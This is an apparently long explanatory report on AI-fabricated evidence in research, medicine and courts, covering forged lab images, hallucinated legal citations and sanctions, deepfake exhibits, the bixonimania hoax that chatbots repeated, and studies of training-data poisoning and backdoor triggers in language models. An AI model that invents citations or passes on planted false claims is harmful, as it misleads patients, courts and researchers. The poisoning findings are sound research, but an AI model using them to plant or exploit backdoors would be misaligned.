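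The researchers collected 52 genuine images from 16 published studies. Some were western blots, and others showed tumours grown under the skin of laboratory animals. The researchers gave each image to ChatGPT Images 2.0 with plain-language instructions such as "preserve the background and reverse the protein trend". They usually needed five to ten attempts per image and did not edit the results by hand.

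They then showed the 52 genuine and 52 altered images to 24 researchers with PhDs and more than five years' experience, all of them active peer reviewers. The reviewers' average accuracy was 50.5 percent. They suspected 38.5 percent of the altered images and the same share of the genuine ones, so an image they suspected was as likely to be genuine as altered.

Luo and colleagues also tried three commercial detectors, which score each image on how likely it is to be AI-generated. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen fake higher than a randomly chosen genuine image. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

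| Detector | AUC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI or Not | 0.790 | 0.695 to 0.885 |
| Is It AI | 0.733 | 0.645 to 0.821 |
| Illuminarty | 0.485 | 0.372 to 0.598 |

The best detector would therefore rate a fake as more suspicious than a genuine image about four times out of five. It clearly outperforms the reviewers, but a journal that relied on it would still have to choose between missing many fakes and accusing many honest authors. The companies designed these detectors mainly for ordinary pictures, so software built for laboratory images might do better.

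The experiment was small and covered only two kinds of image. Luo and colleagues also discarded failed forgeries, so their results do not show how often a first attempt would succeed. But a real forger would discard failures too, and ten attempts cost very little.

Medical scans and photographs raise the same problem. RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) describes a study in the journal *Radiology* on AI-generated X-rays. Priante and Gabanelli report that the study's 17 radiologists recognised only 41 percent of the fakes.

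Leading journals have also published altered images. AIhub's *Anyone can fake a scientific image with AI* (2026) notes that the *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted a paper in April 2026 because the authors had manipulated a clinical image with AI. According to Priante and Gabanelli, the image supposedly showed casts formed in a patient's airways after a fire, and the authors said they had used AI to make it tidier. If so, they may have altered a picture of a real patient, which is a different offence from inventing one.

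### Has fabricated material reached patients?

None of these studies or the published accounts of the *Lancet* audit cited here traces an AI-fabricated reference, dataset or image to a named clinical guideline or the treatment of a patient. Topaz told Columbia Nursing that other papers already cite some of the false references and that some "appear in systematic reviews that inform clinical care", but did not name the reviews. Topaz also told CBS News that false references "will end up in those guidelines", which is a reasonable fear but still a prediction.

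False references have appeared in health policy documents. GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, analysed fabricated sources in the US government's 2025 "Make America Healthy Again" report. Retraction Watch reported that a World Bank paper on obesity trends contained at least 14 fake references. Neither document is a clinical guideline.

Unreliable data can quickly affect treatment, as a case from before ChatGPT shows. In May 2020, *The Lancet* published a study linking the drug hydroxychloroquine to higher death rates among COVID-19 patients. The data supposedly came from about 96,000 patients' records collected by a company called Surgisphere. Within days, the World Health Organization paused the hydroxychloroquine part of its international trial. The journal retracted the study in early June, after Surgisphere refused to give independent reviewers the full data.

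The Surgisphere study was so prominent that other researchers questioned it almost immediately. The influence of an obscure paper is much harder to trace. A guideline may cite a systematic review that covers dozens of trials, and a patient's medical record rarely mentions any of them. The lack of a documented case is therefore only weak evidence that no patient has been harmed.

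## How do invented cases and false evidence reach the courts?

A fabricated reference is easier to trace in court than in medicine. Judges explain their decisions in writing and name the earlier cases they rely on. When a lawyer cites an invented case, the public file usually contains the lawyer's brief, the opponent's reply and the judge's ruling, so a reader can often see who noticed the invention and what happened next.

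### What a citation does and who checks it

In common-law countries such as the United States and Canada, courts generally have to follow earlier rulings by higher courts on the same question. A lawyer who finds such a ruling can argue that the judge must follow it. The citation gives the parties' names, the volume and page of the published reports, the court and the year, so that the judge can look the ruling up. An invented ruling has no authority, even if the rule it states sounds sensible.

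The lawyer who signs the brief, the opposing side and the judge's staff can all check any case that matters to the decision. Looking up a citation in Westlaw or LexisNexis, the two main commercial databases of American law, usually takes a minute or two. The result is also more conclusive than a search for a clinical trial in PubMed, because the judgments in a legal database come from the courts and a litigant would find it very hard to add an invented one.

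Invented cases still get through, partly because American courts leave most of the work to the parties. In *Whiting v. City of Athens*, an opinion for the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, Bush (2026) explains that judges rely on the parties to frame the issues and do not search the record themselves. A busy judge may look up only the citations that seem decisive or that the other side disputes.

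The other side may not be able to dispute invented cases. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database that the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin maintains, summarises a 2025 dispute before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. A woman without a lawyer cited four nonexistent cases, three of them supposedly from the Supreme Court of Canada, and explained in detail what each had decided. The owner of the company she was suing had no lawyer either and struggled to understand her argument. The tribunal pointed out that a language model can produce long submissions quickly, while the other party needs much longer to find out which cases are real. It accepted that she had not known the cases were fake, but ordered her to pay 500 Canadian dollars for the owner's wasted time.

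Having a lawyer on the opposing side is not always a safeguard against invented cases and false evidence. In June, Amir (2026) reported in *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI* that a judge had removed lawyers from a case after discovering that both sides had used AI to argue it.

Bush also quotes an explanation of why false citations tend to appear at important points. Models are more likely to hallucinate when little or no real legal authority supports what the user wants to say. A lawyer who asks for a case supporting a weak argument is therefore especially likely to receive an invented one, and has the least incentive to question it.

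### Mata v. Avianca

In the first prominent case, in 2023, two New York lawyers suing the airline Avianca for an injured passenger filed a brief with citations from ChatGPT. ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K* reports that six of the opinions they relied on did not exist. The lawyers first cited the cases on 1 March but did not begin to admit the truth until 25 May, after the judge had ordered one of them to explain why he should not be penalized.

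Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He also made the lawyers write to every judge ChatGPT had named as the author of a fake opinion. In the *Mata v Avianca sanctions order*, Castel wrote that using a reliable AI tool is not inherently improper, but that existing rules require lawyers to ensure that their filings are accurate. He found that they had acted in bad faith because they had consciously avoided learning the truth and had made false statements to the court. The original brief was probably misinformation that the lawyers believed, but they made the later false statements themselves.

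### What the database counts

On 10 October 2026, Charlotin's database listed 2,184 cases worldwide, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data. It had listed 116 in May 2025, when the programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote about it, and 979 by mid-December.

Charlotin's database includes a decision if it discusses the use of AI more than in passing and the court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. As an exception, it also includes some decisions in which someone alleged the use of AI but the court did not confirm it. He says the database does not track all fake citations.

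A false citation therefore reaches the database only if someone notices it, a judge writes about it, and Charlotin learns of the decision. The true number of such filings would be about 4,400 if courts had noticed and discussed half of them, and about 44,000 if they had noticed and discussed one in 20. Nobody knows the real proportion, or how many filings people prepared with AI, so the database cannot be used to calculate how often such filings contain false citations.

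The growth is also hard to interpret. More people now use AI for legal work, and judges and opposing lawyers have learned to look for fake cases. Both changes would increase the count. Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) calls the rise in 2025 an explosion and reports that fabricated citations are the most common type of incident, ahead of misrepresented precedents and false quotations. That order may partly reflect how easy each type is to catch, since a quick search can reveal that a case doesn't exist, but someone has to read a real case to discover that it was misrepresented.

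Vaquill AI analysed the American entries and counted 885 involving people representing themselves and 587 involving lawyers, with one entry in both groups. Entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, and had reached 361 in 2026 with more than two months of the year left. Only 116 of the lawyers' entries mention a professional sanction, and many others record no more than a warning.

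Court records also cannot show how well lawyers and judges spot false legal text, because nobody counts the fakes they miss. Measuring that would take a controlled test like the ones with the German physicians and the security professionals. Judges could read a mixture of sound and false briefs, first without help and then with a legal database, and researchers could calculate sensitivity and specificity for each condition. Judges might do better than the physicians, since judges expect each side to slant its account.

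### Why penalties vary so much

In March 2026, the Sixth Circuit punished two Tennessee lawyers after finding more than two dozen fake citations and factual misstatements in their briefs. The case, *Whiting*, began with a dispute at a city fireworks show. In one brief, the lawyers complained that a lower court had penalised them without warning, although the city had filed a motion asking for that penalty.

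The court ordered the lawyers to supply copies of the cases they had cited, explain how they had checked them, and disclose whether they had used AI. They refused, called the order void and accused the court of harassing them. The court then fined them $15,000 each and made them jointly responsible for the other side's legal fees in all three appeals and for double its costs.

Bush wrote that the appeals courts' rule on frivolous appeals allows only fees and costs, so the court added the fines under its inherent power, which requires bad faith. The court held that any reasonable lawyer should know a case has no merit if the only authority for it is imaginary, and that these lawyers had made matters worse by failing to explain themselves. It also rejected the argument that a fake case does no harm when some genuine authority supports the same point.

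The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyers Citing Nonexistent Cases Ordered to Pay Opponents' Attorney Fees, Double Costs* (2026) reproduces the court's reasons for the size of the penalty: the misconduct affected three appeals, courts had disciplined both lawyers for dishonesty before, and smaller fines had "plainly been inadequate" to stop a continuous stream of similar cases. Those cases show that small fines have not solved the problem, but they are not evidence that larger fines will.

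The Sixth Circuit never expressly found that AI had produced the fake citations, according to LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026).

Other penalties have ranged from a few thousand dollars to more than $100,000, and much of the difference depends on how the lawyers behaved after someone noticed the problem. Vaquill AI summarises several examples:

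- In *Fletcher v. Experian*, in February 2026, the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming.
- In *Lnu v. Blanche*, in June 2026, the Ninth Circuit fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. They had filed a correction without disclosing that they had used AI.
- In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a federal court in Oregon imposed penalties and fees of $110,204 in two orders, the second in March 2026. The lawyers had deleted the fake cases from their brief but kept the statements of law that depended on them, which the court called a cover-up.

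Clients can suffer too. The Oregon court also dismissed the claims permanently, according to an earlier version of Charlotin's database. In Canada, a tribunal ordered a lawyer to pay the Law Society of Ontario $31,150 in costs. An expert told Law Times, for *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026), that nobody else in Canada had been ordered to pay so much in a case of this kind.

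Fee awards can compensate lawyers for checking an opponent's citations. In October 2026, a New York federal judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. The judge had already imposed sanctions that ended the case. But lawyers have to do the checking before they can collect any money, and in this case the lawyer who owed it gave them what the judge called the "runaround".

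### False authority in judges' own orders

A fake citation in a brief can do only limited harm if the judge ignores it. The risk is greater if the citation enters a ruling, because the parties must obey the ruling and later courts may cite it.

In a 2025 California case, lawyers from two firms filed a brief based on an outline that one of them had produced with AI, and nobody had checked the citations. The court had appointed a retired judge as special master to handle part of the dispute. He noticed two problems, but the corrected brief still contained six AI errors. Charlotin's summary says that the false material nearly made it into a judicial order, a prospect the special master called "scary". He rejected every version of the brief and ordered the firms to pay $31,100.

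False material reached a court order in Mississippi on 20 July 2025, when Judge Henry Wingate temporarily blocked a state law restricting diversity programmes in public schools and colleges. The appeals court later found that the order listed 11 plaintiffs who had never been part of the case, quoted four phrases that did not appear in the law, and cited statements from four people who might not exist (Robinson, 2026, *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*).

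The state's lawyers reported the errors two days later. They could find most of them without special research because they knew who had sued the state and could read the law. Wingate replaced the order with a corrected version bearing the original date and removed the first one from public view. He refused the state's request to restore it and called the mistakes clerical.

The corrected version still cited a nonexistent case, *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, and the citation stayed in the order after the news site Mississippi Today questioned it that same month. After a US senator asked about AI in October 2025, Wingate said that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity on an early draft, which the court had published by mistake before the usual review.

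On 22 October 2026, 15 months after the first order, the Fifth Circuit cancelled Wingate's later, longer-lasting injunction against the law and ordered a new judge for the case. Arrington (2026) reports in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* that the appeals court called itself "lucky" that the state had filed a copy of the original order, because the public record would not otherwise have contained it.

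The adversarial process worked in part. The state caught the most obvious errors almost at once, but it could not force the judge to explain them, and the fake case survived until the appeal. We cannot conclude that AI kept the law blocked for 15 months, because the appeals court also held that Wingate had misread genuine Supreme Court rulings. He might have reached the same decision without the false material.

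Wingate was the second federal judge to withdraw an error-filled ruling that summer, according to ABA Journal's *After second federal judge withdraws error-riddled ruling, litigants seek explanation*. The cause of such errors cannot always be established. In December 2025, readers of a Scottish employment tribunal's judgment alleged that AI had invented some of its quotations. The tribunal issued a correction but denied that AI was responsible. Charlotin lists the case as an allegation and finds the tribunal's explanation unconvincing.

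### Errors in tools built for lawyers

Many lawyers use research products that should be safer than a general chatbot. These products use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software searches a database of real law and a language model writes an answer from the results. The model relies less on what it learned in training, but it can still misread the results or add something that isn't in them.

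A 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues found that leading tools of this kind hallucinated at rates of 17 to 33 percent, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Citing a real case for something it did not decide is also a hallucination, so we cannot tell from these figures how often the tools invent cases. Companies may also have changed their products since the tests.

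Court decisions offer more recent but much cruder evidence. Vaquill AI found that 117 of the American entries involving lawyers name the AI tool, and about half of these name ChatGPT or one of its underlying models. Roughly 30 to 40 name a product sold to lawyers. These numbers don't show which tools are more reliable, because we don't know how many lawyers use each one and because a lawyer facing a penalty has an incentive to blame a respected product.

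Still, some lawyers have evidently trusted specialist tools too much. In a 2025 case in Charlotin's database, lawyers who had cited a fake case told a California court that they had used Lexis+ AI, and stressed that its maker advertised "hallucination-free legal citations". In *United States v. Farris* (April 2026), a lawyer admitted using Westlaw's CoCounsel, and the Sixth Circuit warned that even tools from trusted legal technology companies can still make errors.

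### Fabricated evidence

Litigants can also use AI to invent facts. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports that the state's highest court fined a lawyer for presenting police testimony that ChatGPT had made up. Such testimony is relatively easy to expose because the court can compare it with the trial record.

Courts may have no official record to check a private video, message or letter against. In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a California housing dispute, plaintiffs without a lawyer asked the court to rule in their favour without a trial, supporting the request with videos that supposedly showed a witness speaking. Judge Victoria Kolakowski came to suspect that AI had altered or created at least nine of their exhibits, according to eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025).

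Legal Futures' *The next frontier of AI in the courts* describes what made the judge suspicious. The person in the videos spoke in a monotone, did not pause where a speaker normally would, and used odd words, and her mouth did not match what she was saying. The judge ordered the plaintiffs to explain. They answered in part that an iPhone 6 Plus running iOS 12.5.5 had captured the evidence. According to EDRM, an organisation for specialists in electronic evidence, the judge pointed out that Apple's AI features required iOS 18 and a much newer phone.

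In September 2025, Kolakowski dismissed the lawsuit. She considered a fine too light and a referral for criminal prosecution too severe, according to the law firm PilieroMazza's article *Artificial Intelligence or Artificial Interference*. In November, she refused to reconsider the dismissal. TechSpot's *Judge dismisses lawsuit twice due to alleged deepfake video testimony* attributes the video to lawyers, but the plaintiffs were representing themselves.

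In a later dispute, over written documents, the International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation, asked a federal court in Dallas in December 2025 to punish a woman who was suing it. Its *Defendant's Motion for Sanctions for AI-Generated Document Production and Brief in Support* (2025) alleges that she supplied AI-generated documents when it requested evidence for her claims. This accusation comes from one party and is not a court finding.

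The differences between these kinds of false material affect who can check them and how:

| False material | How to check it | Who can do so |
|---|---|---|
| Invented case | Search a legal database | Almost anyone with access |
| Real case cited for the wrong point | Read the judgment | Someone who understands the law involved |
| Invented trial testimony | Compare it with the court's record | The court and the parties |
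| Private message, letter or recording | Examine the original file or device, find another copy, or question the people involved | Often only the other party or a hired expert |

If someone submits a fake text message, the supposed recipient can look for it on their own phone. But not finding it proves little, because the person who submitted it can say the recipient deleted it. If the supposed sender has died, or the message was between two people on the same side, the opponent may have nothing to compare it with.

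Kolakowski caught the *Mendones* videos largely because they were poor, so that success is weak evidence that courts would catch better forgeries. The expert reviewers did no better than chance at spotting altered laboratory images, and a typed letter has no face or voice that could reveal it as fake. The known cases may therefore be mostly clumsy attempts, just as Charlotin's database contains only the citations that somebody noticed.

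### Doubts about genuine evidence

As people learn that AI can fabricate evidence, a dishonest party can also claim that a genuine recording is fake. Castel anticipated a version of this problem in *Mata*. His list of the harms of fake opinions, quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy, includes the possibility that a future litigant will defy a real ruling by pretending to doubt its authenticity.

That claim would usually fail quickly, because the court that issued a ruling can confirm it. The same claim about a private recording could be much harder to answer. Someone might have a genuine voicemail containing a threat, but have replaced the phone that received it and kept only a copy. The caller could deny leaving it and suggest that AI had imitated their voice. The recipient might then have to pay an expert to examine the copy, and the expert might not be able to reach a firm conclusion.

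Judges can also mistake genuine recordings for fakes even when no party is dishonest. Some of the signs Kolakowski noticed, such as a flat voice and missing pauses, also occur when a nervous witness reads from a script. In *Mendones* she had other evidence, including the implausible account of the phone. A judge who relied only on the speaker's manner would catch some forgeries but also reject some genuine recordings, and the people least able to afford an expert would find it hardest to prove the judge wrong.

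## Do AI systems repeat fabricated expert material?

Many professionals now ask a chatbot before they open any document. If a false study or report is online, the chatbot may repeat it, and a reader who sees only the answer misses any clues in the original that it was false. Several experiments show that AI systems repeat fabricated material, but how often they do so depends on the subject, the wording and how the material reached them.

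### Three routes into an answer

A false claim can get into an answer in three ways. It may be in the training text, in which case the model may repeat it without consulting any source. The system may find it through a web search. Or users may supply it, for instance by pasting in a hospital letter and asking for a summary.

How false material reaches an AI system affects how the error can be corrected. Taking a false study offline stops search tools from finding it, but doesn't change a model already trained on it. If the user gives the system a letter from their own computer that contains a false sentence, neither the developer nor the publisher can remove that sentence from the letter.

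Researchers can test how a model got a fabricated claim by switching off web search and asking a question that doesn't mention the claim. If the model still produces the claim, it probably learned it in training. Without this test, researchers often have to infer from dates how the model got the claim.

### An invented eye disease

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, wanted to show students how information gets from the web into chatbots. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she explains that much training text comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit that has copied web pages since 2007. Her team invented bixonimania, a condition in which too much blue light from screens supposedly turns the eyelids pink. She consulted doctors and patients to make the hoax as harmless as possible.

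Starting in March 2024, the team put two posts on the blogging site Medium and then two papers on the server Preprints.org. *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024) reports that the condition affects about 1 in 90,000 people and that software can detect it with 92 percent accuracy. The next sentence calls this an impressive feat, "as this entire paper is made up". The funders include a foundation named after Sideshow Bob, a villain in *The Simpsons*, and one reference, labelled "Fictional Reference", leads to a Medium post. The listed authors, Izgubljenovic, Tippet and colleagues (2024), do not exist. The server received the paper on 15 April and approved it ten days later.

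The other preprint, *Bixonimania* (2024), appeared on 6 May and describes a randomised trial on "fifty made-up individuals". It reports that people with Fitzpatrick skin types Q and Z were most affected, although the real Fitzpatrick scale runs from I to VI. Both papers also define blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, roughly the range from green to red. A specialist might have noticed these errors, but any careful reader of either paper would have seen that its patients were invented.

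According to Smithsonian Magazine, in April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit it. Some of the answers were to questions that named bixonimania, which gave the chatbots the word to look up, while others were to questions about eyelid discolouration and blue light. When Osmanovic Thunström described only symptoms, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis, allergies and other real conditions. They suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled these out and mentioned long hours at a screen.

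The dates suggest that the April answers came from web search. Developers normally stop collecting training text months before they release a model, and the first blog post was only weeks old. The first preprint was online for only the last five days of April and the second did not yet exist, so some or all of the answers may have relied on the blog posts alone. Later models may well have learned the word in training, but the April answers are poor evidence of that.

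A peer-reviewed journal article also repeated the hoax. In November 2024, *Cureus* published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), a study of dark circles around the eyes in 250 patients at a hospital in northern India. The study found that patients with darker circles spent more time looking at screens. Its discussion section describes bixonimania as an emerging form of the condition, linked to blue light, and cites a hoax preprint.

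Osmanovic Thunström believes that this citation made chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real, because a peer-reviewed journal now mentioned it. That is plausible, but showing it would require comparing answers from before and after the paper appeared. The April answers can't show this effect because they came seven months before the paper.

The editor-in-chief of *Cureus* retracted the paper on 30 March 2026, 16 months after publication. According to the newsletter aicentral, an enquiry from *Nature* prompted the decision. The notice, *Retraction* (2026), points to three irrelevant references in the paper, including one to a fictitious disease, and states that the editorial staff no longer have confidence in the work's accuracy or provenance. The authors disagree with the retraction. The notice does not accuse them of inventing patients, so by retracting the paper the journal took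 the strict view of false references that some former editors favour.

Preprints.org withdrew the second hoax paper on 10 April 2026, three days after *Nature* reported on the experiment, and has also taken down the first. It gave fabricated content as the reason in its withdrawal notice, which still carries the names Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep (2024). In May, a viral thread claimed that ChatGPT had diagnosed 40 million people with bixonimania. As aicentral points out, that number was OpenAI's estimate of how many health questions ChatGPT receives each day.

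### Why an invented disease is an easy case

The bixonimania experiment probably overstates how easily a few false pages could change a chatbot's answers about a familiar drug. When the team published its first post, a search for "bixonimania" could return only the hoax, and no textbook contradicts it. A few pages claiming that aspirin cures diabetes would compete with thousands of accurate pages about aspirin, both in search results and in the model's training text.

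However, a forger can choose a subject with few sources. An experimental drug, a recently named hacking group or a software flaw announced that morning may have only one or two pages about it. A chatbot that rejected every thinly documented term would also reject real new diseases and flaws, which have few sources at first. The better defence is to read the source. That would have been enough in this case because the source contained jokes, but it would not expose a forger who left them out.

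### False claims in a document the user supplies

In February 2026, *The Lancet Digital Health* published a study by Mahmud Omar and colleagues that tested how AI models respond to false material in pasted documents. *Can Medical AI Lie?*, a press release from Mount Sinai, where Omar's co-authors work, describes three kinds of material: real hospital discharge summaries with one false recommendation added, health myths from the discussion site Reddit, and 300 short cases written by doctors. One altered summary advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk, and several models treated this as ordinary guidance.

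The press release mentions nine models and more than a million prompts. A *Lancet* commentary that the University of Nebraska Medical Center reposted gives 20 models and 3.4 million prompts, as do several detailed accounts of the results, so the larger figures are probably right.

The researchers presented each claim once in neutral wording and ten times with a faulty argument attached, according to HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation*. The table combines rates from Science-Based Medicine (a website that examines medical claims), Medical Brief, and Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements*.

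| How the false claim appeared | Share accepted |
|---|---|
| Neutral wording, all material | 32% |
| Neutral wording, discharge summaries | 46.1% |
| Neutral wording, Reddit myths | 8.9% |
| "A senior clinician endorses this" | 34.6% |
| "Ignoring this could lead to disaster" | 33.9% |
| "Many people support this" | About 12% |

Most of the faulty arguments made the models less likely to accept the fabricated material. An appeal to popularity, for example, lowered acceptance by almost 20 percentage points, perhaps because such appeals often accompany bad advice in the training text. Only the appeal to a senior clinician and the warning of disaster raised acceptance.

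Live Science's *Rectal garlic insertion for immune support* reports that the models failed much more often when the same claim appeared in clinical language. According to Omar, models have learned to associate such language with authority and do not test whether the claim is true. But the gap between the failure rates, 46.1 and 8.9 percent, reflects more than wording, because by Mount Sinai's description the discharge summaries and the Reddit posts came from different sources and contained different falsehoods. Reddit myths are often well known, and many web pages debunk them. A single bad recommendation in an otherwise accurate hospital summary is harder to notice, whatever its style.

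The appeal to a senior clinician provides a cleaner comparison, because the researchers added it to the same claims they had presented neutrally. It raised acceptance by less than three percentage points, so the evidence that a doctor's endorsement makes models more likely to accept a claim is much weaker than the headline contrast suggests.

Every prompt contained misinformation, so the study measured how often models accepted false claims but not how often they would reject true ones. We therefore cannot calculate a d′ for these models, as we could for the German physicians, who also judged true abstracts. Dennstädt explains that MediPhi, a model for medical use, accepted none of the false claims only because it refused to answer almost every question.

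GPT-4o accepted 10.6 percent of the false claims, while Gemma-3-4B-it, a small model from Google, accepted up to 64 percent. Models with extra medical training often did worse than general ones, so hospitals cannot assume that a product is safer because its developer fine-tuned it on medical text.

The researchers asked the models whether the claims were correct. Doctors are more likely to ask for a summary, and a model that summarises a letter faithfully will repeat any mistakes in it unless told to look for them. Models could therefore repeat errors more often in ordinary use than in this test.

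Medical knowledge alone does not prevent AI systems from repeating fabricated material. *When Helpfulness Backfires* tested models with illogical requests, such as telling patients to avoid a branded drug and take its generic version on safety grounds, even though both have the same active ingredient. The models did not reliably resist these requests, even when they had the knowledge to recognise the mistake.

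### False claims in the training text

Alber and colleagues trained a model themselves to find out what happens when it learns from false text, in a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*. NYU Langone, the New York hospital system where some of the researchers work, reports that replacing as little as 0.001 percent of the training data with medical misinformation significantly raised the risk of harmful answers.

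In a training set of 100 billion words, 0.001 percent is a million words, or 500 articles of 2,000 words each. If the effect depends on that share, an attacker would need 10,000 such articles to affect a model trained on 20 times as much text, so larger models would be harder to corrupt.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that an attack's success depends more on the number of malicious documents in the training data than on their share of it. The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and almost the same number of malicious documents was enough to compromise each one, although the largest models had learned from 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Further training on clean text weakened the attack somewhat.

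These attacks planted a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave when its input contains a particular trigger. A trigger can be a phrase that, like "bixonimania", appears nowhere else in the training text, whereas a false claim about a common drug competes with other text about that drug. The near-constant number may therefore hold for invented terms but not for familiar subjects.

Alber and colleagues put the false text directly into their training data. A forger would have to publish it where a developer's software would collect it, and the text would then have to get past filters that remove poor or duplicate pages. The experiment shows how sensitive a model can be to false text, but it does not measure how much planted text reaches commercial models.

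In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) planted false biomedical facts in a model by altering its internal settings rather than its training text. The model's performance on other tasks held up. Someone could alter a downloadable model this way and pass it on, and a hospital that tested it on standard medical questions might see nothing wrong.

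As a defence, Alber and colleagues proposed checking a model's answers against a knowledge graph of established links between diseases, drugs and other medical concepts. Software looks for each link stated in an answer, such as a drug treating a disease, and flags the answer if the link is missing from the graph. The check should work well on bixonimania, which no reputable database would contain. But it would also flag true findings too new to be in the graph, and it depends on keeping false links out, which can be difficult, as the Maryland group showed by poisoning a security graph.

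### Papers that journals have withdrawn

A retraction is meant to warn readers not to rely on a paper. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (2026), Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues tested whether AI tools pass this warning on. They chose 15 retracted papers, made up of the ten most cited and the five most recently retracted as of 23 May 2025. Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper linking a vaccine to autism was among the 15.

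Between June and September 2025, the researchers put five questions about each paper to the free versions of nine tools. Two were about the paper's general topic, to test whether the tool would cite the paper without a warning. In the other three, the researchers asked the tool to summarize the paper, say whether the journal had retracted it, and explain why.

| Tool | Papers with all five answers right (of 15) | Papers cited in topic overviews without a warning (of 15) |
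|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |

The bottom three tools are products for researchers, and none of them handled a single paper correctly throughout. Labenbacher and colleagues could not confirm the cause, but they suggest that these products may rely on databases that are not updated when a journal retracts a paper. If so, the fault lies in retrieval, and the companies could fix it without training a new model.

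The overview column calls for caution, since a tool may leave out a retracted paper only because it never found it. Copilot cited the fewest retracted papers without a warning, yet it answered all five questions correctly for only four papers. The researchers also marked vague wording such as "heavily criticized" as wrong. This is reasonable for a medical reviewer who needs a clear answer, but it means the scores understate how much information the tools had.

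Retracted papers are also an imperfect stand-in for fabricated ones. The 15 include a large trial of the Mediterranean diet that had problems in how it assigned participants to groups. The corrected version, published later, reached much the same conclusion. A chatbot that repeated that conclusion would have broken a rule of good scholarship but would not have misled readers much.

### What newer models change

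Most of these results come from models that their developers have since replaced. The GPT-4o and Llama 3 models that Omar and colleagues tested date from 2024, and the retraction test ended in September 2025. GPT-4o scored much better than Gemma, which shows that the tendency to accept false claims varies between language models.

Results on related tasks suggest that AI systems are improving. In Topaz's test, models released in 2026 invented fewer references than older models, and Claude identified many of the fake SQLite flaws that had got into official databases. A current system that opens several sources and reads them in full should also notice a sentence stating that a paper is made up. We can't infer from this how such a system would treat a sober, well-written account of a trial that never took place.

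Asking today's chatbots about bixonimania would not show whether they still repeat fabricated expert material. News coverage has filled the web with accurate pages calling it a hoax, so a chatbot can now get the right answer from the web, just as it once got the wrong one. A fair test would need a new invented disease and a way to turn off web search, and the researchers would have to keep the hoax secret until they had finished.

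### The feedback loop

These routes could form a loop in which a model invents a claim, an author publishes it, other authors cite it, and a later model finds or learns it and repeats it to new authors. Researchers have seen several parts of this loop separately.

| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| AI inventions appear in published work | Observed in journals and court filings, although the cause of an individual error is often uncertain |
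| Other authors cite false material | Observed with bixonimania, which researchers planted on purpose |
| AI systems find the material and repeat it | Observed with bixonimania and probably with retracted papers |
| New models learn it in training | Produced in laboratory experiments, but hard to trace in commercial models |
| Authors publish what the AI repeated | Suspected in the *Cureus* case, but not established |

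Osmanovic Thunström attributes the *Cureus* paper's citation of the hoax to researchers using AI tools to compile references without checking them, according to aicentral. If its authors did find the hoax through a chatbot, the paper would come closest to completing the loop, but they could also have found the preprint through an ordinary search for blue light and eyelids.

The loop's importance depends on the average number of new published copies each false claim produces through AI answers, which nobody has measured. If 1,000 false claims each produced half a copy on average, and every copy did the same, the total would level off at 2,000. If each produced more than one, the total would keep growing until editors or developers stepped in.

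The 26 models in Topaz's test mostly invented new references instead of repeating old fabrications. New fabrications may therefore be a bigger problem than recycled ones, at least when models answer without web search. The balance could be different with search on, since that is probably how the chatbots found bixonimania.

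## How much of this is deliberate, and who does it?

The best-documented large-scale deception is commercial. Paper mills sell research papers, or places in the author list, to people who need publications for their careers. There are few proven attempts to use AI to sabotage medical, legal or security decisions, and most of the false citations and bug reports on record seem to result from carelessness.

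Intent is often hard to establish, so it helps to grade each case by the evidence for it.

| Evidence of intent | Example |
|---|---|
| Admission | The researchers who invented bixonimania explained that it was a hoax |
| Court ruling or investigation | The judge in *Mata* ruled that the lawyers had acted in bad faith |
| Inference from a pattern | Papers by supposedly unrelated teams contain the same laboratory image |
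| Unknown | Nobody has established who submitted the fake SQLite flaws, or why |

### How paper mills work

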